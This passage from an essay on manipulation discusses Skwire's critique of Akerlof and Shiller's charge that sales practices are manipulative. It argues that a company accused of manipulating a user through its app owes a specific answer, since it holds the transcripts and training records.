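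Calling a practice manipulative can also be disrespectful to the people the charge is supposed to protect. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire suggests that they do so because they consider the customers' choices too irrational to explain in any other way. If she is right, the charge reflects what Akerlof and Shiller would have bought more than how the sellers behaved. The seven questions help because they require anyone who makes the charge to point to a false claim, some pressure or another feature of the sale, and not just to a purchase that seems foolish to him.

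How precise someone needs to be should therefore depend on who they are. A user who tells a company that its app manipulated her shouldn't have to say which definition she means. The company has the transcripts, instructions and training records, so it can be expected to answer in more specific terms.
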